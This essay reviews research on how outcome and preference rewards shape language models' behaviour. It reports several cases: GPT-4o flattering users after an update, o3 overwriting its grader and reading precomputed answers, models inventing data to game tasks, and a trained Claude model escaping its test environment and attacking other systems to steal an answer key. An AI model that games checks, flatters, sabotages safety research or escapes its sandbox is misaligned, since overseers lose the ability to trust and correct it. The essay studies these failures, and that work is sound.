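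Outcome training may not explain this drop, because Li and Shirado produced a similar one without any training. When they had GPT-4o work through the public goods game in 15 steps, its cooperation fell from 96% to 33%. GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one example the last step was to consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest, so the procedure pushed the model towards a selfish answer. Even so, deliberation can evidently make a model selfish whatever reward it was trained on, although Claude's small drop shows that this doesn't always happen.

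Li and Shirado compare their result with an experiment in which people who decided quickly contributed more than people who took their time. By that comparison, a reasoning model resembles a person who takes time to calculate. But other researchers dispute the interpretation of that experiment, and Li and Shirado had no people play their own games, so it isn't obvious that cooperating 96% of the time is more human-like than cooperating 20% of the time.

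*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) has a human benchmark because it adapts a 2006 experiment by the economist Özgür Gürerk and colleagues. In each of 15 rounds, seven copies of a model chose between two groups, one of which let members punish or reward each other. Each copy then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. Each token spent on punishment took three from the other player, and each token spent on a reward gave the other player one. Free riders here are players who contributed five tokens or fewer.

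| Players | Average contribution | Free riders | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | near 0% by the end | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 0.00 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 0.60 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 0.88 |

Llama contributed almost exactly as much as people did, but it almost always used rewards to keep cooperation going, while people mostly used punishment. The reasoning models contributed less than people did, yet most of them were closer to people in their use of punishment. A ranking of the models by human-likeness would therefore depend on whether it was based on contributions or on the use of reward and punishment.

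People and models may also reach cooperation differently. Many people started in the group without sanctions and switched over time, whereas Llama's players chose the group with sanctions in more than 99% of decisions. More reasoning didn't always mean less cooperation. o3-mini's average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens at low reasoning effort to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high, although Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues could afford only one run at the highest setting.

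de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, compared models with people in 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a scripted partner. They varied the partner's reputation, its strategy (generous or exploitative) and the emotions on its face. Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, none of them reasoning models, cooperated more with partners who were generous, well regarded or friendly-looking, as people tend to.

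The models' reactions were generally much more uniform than people's. The partner's strategy explained 18% of the variation in people's cooperation that remained after accounting for other factors, compared with 32% for Gemini, 72% for GPT-4o and 96% for Claude. People bring different temperaments and expectations to a game, whereas runs of the same model differ very little. A model may therefore react in the same direction as people without reproducing the range of behaviour found in a group of them.

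The newer reasoning models in the study (Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2) relied mainly on strategy and reputation. In the last round, when their partner could no longer retaliate, some kept cooperating while others systematically betrayed their partner, which is the best move according to game theory and one that people sometimes make. de Melo and colleagues point out that the two generations of models also differ in training data, size, RLHF procedures and safety tuning, so the change can't be attributed to reasoning alone. Most of the comparisons by Li and Shirado and by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues have the same problem.

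### Successive versions of one model

A cleaner experiment would save one model after instruction tuning, after preference training and after outcome training, then compare each version's decisions with people's in multi-round games. No published study appears to have done this.

The closest substitute is in SimBench, where Hu and colleagues tested several versions of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Its developers applied instruction tuning, then DPO, then outcome reward, and *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) retrains the model in the same order. The final "Instruct" versions can therefore show the effect of adding outcome reward. The table gives their SimBench scores.

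| Parameters | Base | After instruction tuning | After preference training | After outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 2.6 | −11.4 | −19.6 | −21.4 |
| 13 billion | 13.8 | −20.5 | 9.4 | 9.6 |
| 32 billion | 15.9 | 11.3 | 19.8 | 18.3 |

Outcome reward changed the scores by less than two points at every model size. Preference training had much larger effects, lowering the smallest model's score by 8 points and raising the other two by 30 and 9. The drop after instruction tuning is harder to interpret because Hu and colleagues switched from token probabilities to stated percentages at that point, and a small model may be bad at stating percentages.

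These figures don't support the idea that outcome reward does more damage than preference reward, at least for answers to single questions. But the score may have changed little simply because this stage changed the model little overall. OLMo 2 is also not a reasoning model, and its preference data came largely from language models' judgments rather than people's.

Shapira and colleagues compared one model with heavier outcome training, MiMo-7B-RL, with its base model. Xiaomi trained MiMo-7B-RL by reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems with automatic checks. Its correlation with people's decisions was lower than its base model's in bargaining (0.18 against 0.43), negotiation (0.22 against 0.35) and persuasion (0.31 against 0.36). In bargaining, the correlation for the conventionally tuned Llama 3.1 8B fell further, from 0.45 to −0.03, while OLMoE's stayed at 0.43.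 Because results vary so much between models, a single pair is weak evidence. The study also took each decision from the very next token after the prompt, so MiMo had no chance to reason as it would in normal use.

Some differences between language models and people appear before any reward training. In *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025), 72 Americans imagined everyday situations in which they felt a named emotion, such as guilt, and rated each situation on 17 scales, including how pleasant it was and how much effort it took. Language models rated the same situations. The models' ratings varied less than people's across situations involving guilt, and separated guilt more sharply from other emotions.

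In six versions of Olmo 3, the lack of variety within each emotion was present from pretraining onwards. The sharp lines between emotions appeared mostly after a later stage of next-token prediction on reasoning-heavy text. Post-training made the model more decisive about each answer but barely changed the overall pattern. A base model is therefore an imperfect stand-in for people, and a reward that left it unchanged would preserve those flaws.

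Other studies of successive model versions didn't compare them with people. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, measured text produced by versions of Olmo 3 and Tülu 3. They found that each model's habits of layout and phrasing emerged during instruction tuning. Preference training then strengthened some and weakened others. An effect that Shapira and colleagues attribute to human approval could likewise have begun with the examples a model imitated before preference training.

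*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested 16 successive versions of Olmo 3 7B Think, a reasoning model, on 76 tasks that invite power-seeking plans, such as evading shutdown or copying itself. GPT-4o judged whether the output showed power-seeking reasoning. The rate was 25% after instruction tuning, 38% after preference training and 46% after 200 steps of outcome training, then fell to 12% by the end.

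Results from an early version of the model would have suggested that outcome reward encourages power-seeking, while results from the final version suggest the opposite. The absolute rates are uncertain because a second LLM judge agreed with GPT-4o only 69% of the time on average. Alparslan and colleagues also cut off responses at 1,024 tokens, which may have stopped some versions mid-reasoning.

The Allen Institute has already done much of the training needed for a direct comparison. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports 1,000 steps of the same outcome training on two models, one with preference training and one with only instruction tuning. The developers compared the resulting models on tests of ability, and the one with preference training did better. Testing the two starting models and the two resulting ones on how well they predict people's decisions in the bargaining and negotiation games would show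 how much each reward, alone and in combination, changes that ability. Researchers would need to have the models play the games themselves to find out whether they also behave like people.

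## What production training and deployed models show

AI companies train much larger models than those in most controlled experiments, and they rarely describe their rewards in full. Outsiders learn about this training mostly from failures that a developer explained or independent testers found. The best-known failures are flattery under preference reward and cheating on tests under outcome reward.

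### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

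OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The GPT-4o update added a signal from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. This signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users can also favour replies that agree with them. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed the flattery on too much focus on short-term feedback.

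This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI called it an early assessment and published no experiment to support it, such as results for a version trained without the thumbs signal. The update also changed the model's use of memory and added fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI didn't say what the primary signal was. If it came from a reward model trained on raters' comparisons, as in standard RLHF, then both signals were forms of human approval, and the raters' comparisons had been restraining the flattery that the thumbs signal encouraged.

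OpenAI tested the update on a small number of users before releasing it, and they seemed to like it. The automated evaluations also looked good, but none of the ones OpenAI used to approve releases measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI relied on the users' response and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

The testers may have noticed more because they saw more replies. A user who gives one warm reply a thumbs-up can't tell that the model would have praised the opposite plan just as warmly. Former OpenAI researcher Ryan Lowe, quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, thinks using thumbs-up data at all is risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

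The update is good evidence that training on approval can produce behaviour people don't want, but much weaker evidence that the model became less human-like. People often flatter each other, especially when their income depends on being liked, and OpenAI didn't compare the model's advice with what a friend or counsellor would have said.

### Cheating by o3

METR tests AI models on software and research tasks and also pays people to attempt them, so it can compare a model's plans with human ones. Few studies of deployed models can do this.

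METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) mostly concerns o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Its program searched the scoring software for the correct answer, which the software had already calculated, and returned that answer. The program also interfered with the timing, so it appeared to run almost infinitely fast. In another task, o3 replaced the function that graded its work with one that always reported success.

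METR found hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on a set of tasks called HCAST and in about 30% of its runs on a second set, RE-Bench, where the model could read the entire scoring function. On one RE-Bench task, o3 hacked in every run. The true rates may be higher, because each of METR's two detection methods missed cases that the other caught.

The model often seemed able to identify this as something users wouldn't want. When METR showed o3 its plan for the graphics program and asked whether it followed the user's intention, o3 answered "no" 10 times out of 10. On some other tasks, it reliably answered "yes". Instructions not to cheat made almost no difference on the task where METR tried them. When METR presented the same task as helping scientists with research with real consequences, o3 still hacked in 14 of 20 attempts, though METR thinks the model could probably detect that the story was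 contrived.

A model can therefore describe what people want and still plan something else, just as a model can predict how people will play a game without playing that way itself. METR also considers a more innocent explanation, that the model treats such tasks as puzzles where unconventional solutions are part of the challenge.

People who did METR's tasks earned more for higher scores, but METR knows of only one case in which a person cheated the way the models did. This is the most direct evidence that a deployed model's plans can differ from those people typically make. The comparison is imperfect because people had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting their clock late, which METR occasionally saw them do, and they may also have worried about getting caught. But these differences seem unlikely to explain such a large gap.

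METR had no access to o3's training, so it could only infer where the cheating came from. It points out that its tasks are probably more like the environments where developers train models to get high scores than like the settings for RLHF.

### Before and after reasoning training

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested this explanation on four pairs of open models. In each pair, the developers had trained the second model from the first with reinforcement learning for reasoning. The researchers placed both models in eight situations where an unintended action would score well. In one, the model had to summarise several articles, but one file was empty and only the format was checked. Inventing a summary for the empty file counted as gaming the task. In another, a sales agent could reach its quarterly quota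 only by recording sales that didn't qualify.

The trained model gamed the tasks more often in every pair, by 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in coding situations and 43% in the others, which is consistent with the models' training, which was mainly on mathematics and code. Some of the increase may reflect ability, since the untrained models sometimes couldn't get far enough in a complicated task to cheat.

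The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of outcome reward. All four trained models learned from automatic checks, but some also trained on scores from reward models, and the OLMo pair differed in preference training. Some of these plans are also human-like. Salespeople record doubtful sales on the last day of a quarter, for example, but few people would think of rewriting the software that grades them, and fewer would have the skill.

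### Rates in 2026

Developers now report cheating and related misconduct in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. Anthropic published the card for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the card's findings, describes two hacks of a kind not seen in any earlier model. In a test of how much it could speed up a training program, the model moved the computation into a function that ran outside the timed part, so the program only looked faster. It also found the data that a grader would use to test its forecasts and trained its forecasting program on that data. Human researchers sometimes train on test data too, by accident or otherwise.

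OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 system card* reports that GPT-5.6 went beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5 did in coding tasks. The highest misconduct rate in OpenAI's chart was about 0.25% of real tasks from its own employees, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the next model had roughly half as many flags for more serious misconduct as GPT-5.6 in a simulation of over 54,000 internal tasks.

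The security company Gray Swan independently tested models in 25 scenarios. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports the lowest rates it found, and UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports some of the highest.

| Model | What the tester counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | HCAST runs in which METR found hacking | 0.7% |
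| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI employees' coding tasks flagged for misconduct | about 0.25% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Monitored outputs in which it bypassed safeguards or permission checks | under 0.01% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Hacks in Gray Swan's scenarios | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Hacks in Gray Swan's scenarios | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | Hacks in Gray Swan's scenarios | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Hacks in Gray Swan's scenarios | 62.8% |

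Only the last four rows are comparable. A model that never encounters a loophole in ordinary work may cheat constantly in a test that offers only loopholes. GPT-5.6 cheated at a low rate in employees' tasks but, as Transformer's headline indicates, cheated so much in tests that its testers couldn't measure it.

In Gray Swan's results, one model cheats in under 1% of scenarios and another in over 60%. If all of these models had substantial outcome training, as leading models usually do, outcome reward alone can't explain that difference. The quality of the checks, the amount of safety training and the preference rewards could all contribute, and the published figures don't separate their effects.

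### Models that reason about the grader

Some models write about how they will be scored. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues noticed that models mentioned the relevant loophole more often after reasoning training, noting, for example, that they could get a good score without knowing the task. The researchers couldn't tell whether the models were thinking about loopholes more or only writing such thoughts down more often.

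Forkast reports that OpenAI found more "metagaming", or reasoning about the test itself and how to do well on it, in GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning than in GPT-5.5's, on both evaluation and training tasks. Byrnes had predicted that a model trained on both automatic checks and LLM judges would try to guess which was grading it, and metagaming is at least a step toward that. It is also a problem for the idea that raters make a model considerate in general, because a model that identifies its grader could limit its considerate behavior to tasks that a person, or a judge standing in for one, is likely to grade.

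### From hacking to other misconduct

Anthropic has run two experiments on what happens when a model learns to hack the company's real training environments. In the first, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues took models that had learned about reward hacks from extra training text and trained them with reinforcement learning in environments they could hack.

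The models learned to exploit the reward. At about the same point in training, they also began to misbehave in ways that earned no reward, such as trying to sabotage research on AI safety. The persona selection model would predict this spread, since a character that cheats on tests is likely to be untrustworthy in other ways. When the training instructions told the model that hacking was acceptable, the bad behaviour spread less, even though the hacks still earned reward.

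Preference training afterwards corrected the models' behaviour in chat, but they continued to misbehave in agentic tasks, where a model takes a series of actions with tools. The training didn't cover tasks of this kind, and its effects didn't reliably carry over to them.

This evidence is limited because the preference training used ordinary chat requests and didn't test whether raters can judge an agent's work. METR thinks that more training to comply with users' wishes, in more varied environments, might be enough to stop the cheating. A developer could also ask raters to compare complete records of what agents did, but these records are long and technical. METR's reviewers sometimes needed specialist knowledge and a careful reading of the code to decide whether an agent had cheated.

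The second experiment used a more capable model and did not produce the same general malice. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model on 80 production environments that they knew it could hack. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment and attacked other organisations' systems to steal an answer key. Its reasoning expressed a strong desire to satisfy the grader. Before this training, the model never made such attacks.

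The model appeared well behaved when there was no obvious grader or when no misconduct would have earned a high score. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it tried to preserve itself or sabotage research, and ordinary tests of its conduct barely revealed the problem. AI agents also left their test environments in several real incidents during 2026, and Qi and colleagues tentatively consider reward hacking in training a plausible contributing cause.

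This experiment deliberately used bad environments. Anthropic describes the result as a plausible stand-in for a training run without the company's usual efforts to prevent and detect hacking. The result therefore indicates what faulty checks can do at scale, but it is little evidence about outcome rewards with sound checks. The behaviour is still very unlike typical human behaviour, since hardly anyone taking a test would attack another company to get the answers.

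### Rewarding good conduct directly

If bad habits can spread from one task to others, good ones might too. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*. They replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with conversations in which the model was rewarded for 15 traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about risks. They trained a comparison model on the usual data alone, using the same amount of computing.

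A language model wrote the scenarios for the conversations, each with a list of what a good response should do and which mistakes it should avoid. The paper doesn't specify how these criteria were applied during training. Developers usually use an LLM judge to apply rubrics, so that is probably what happened here, and the reward may have involved no human ratings. The reward also didn't depend on matching a single right answer.

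The model trained on these traits did better on 44 of 53 independent evaluations, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. Thirty improvements and three declines were statistically significant. The graders varied, and some of the medical evaluations used criteria written by doctors.

In a stricter test, Jagadeesh and colleagues used only conversations about health. The model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. Its score for avoiding hacks on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40, although the added conversations contained no programming.

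In a comparison more relevant to the debate about raters, Jagadeesh and colleagues kept the conversations from the main experiment but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions. This produced no significant gains on the 10 evaluations they tried, while rewarding specific traits produced seven. A person who picks the better of two replies without guidance is probably judging something closer to general helpfulness. Rewarding those choices may therefore do little to improve a model's conduct elsewhere unless the grader looks for particular virtues. A direct test would need human raters, which this study doesn't appear to have used.

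Part of the improvement came from caution. The trained model refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment evaluations, up from 13.2%, and 2.7% of everyday requests, up from 1.5%. But it also did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers counted only cases where neither model refused.

These results seem to conflict with those of MacDiarmid and colleagues, whose preference training in chat didn't repair agentic behaviour. Timing may be one reason, since OpenAI mixed the good examples into the main training instead of adding them after the model had learned to cheat. The transfer was also incomplete. With the full set of traits, the rate of misconduct in an evaluation of deceptive tool use fell from 91% to 68%. In one measurement on impossible coding tasks, it fell only from 50% to 47%.

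People would probably approve more of the trained model's advice than the comparison model's, but it was not necessarily closer to what they would do themselves. In one example, a student has lost the data for a lab report due in 45 minutes and wants something honest that won't ruin the grade. The comparison model suggested adding typical figures and labelling them as illustrative. The trained model advised against inventing numbers and suggested handing in an incomplete report and writing to the instructor. A teacher would presumably prefer the trained model's plan, but plenty of students would choose the other one.

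### Why deployed models can't settle the question

Leading developers mix the two rewards but don't publish the proportions. OpenAI says the reward signals and their relative weights shape how a model behaves, but it doesn't give the weights. In its September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes post-training only in general terms. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether o3 cheated because it had too much outcome training, because the checks were poor, or because too little of its preference training involved programming tasks.

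Developers also choose which failures to investigate and how to count them. In Gray Swan's tests, the seven models with the lowest hacking rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, yet these companies supplied most of the published examples of misconduct. Companies that publish less may have problems that fewer people know about.

Failures from preference reward are harder to detect than failures from verified reward. METR caught some of o3's cheating because the scores were impossibly high, and could then read the code to confirm it. When a model learns to please its raters, the ratings go up, and a company that relies on them will think the model has improved. OpenAI thought so in April 2025, until the flattery became obvious. Milder cases could easily go unnoticed, so a count of known incidents probably makes preference reward look safer than it is.
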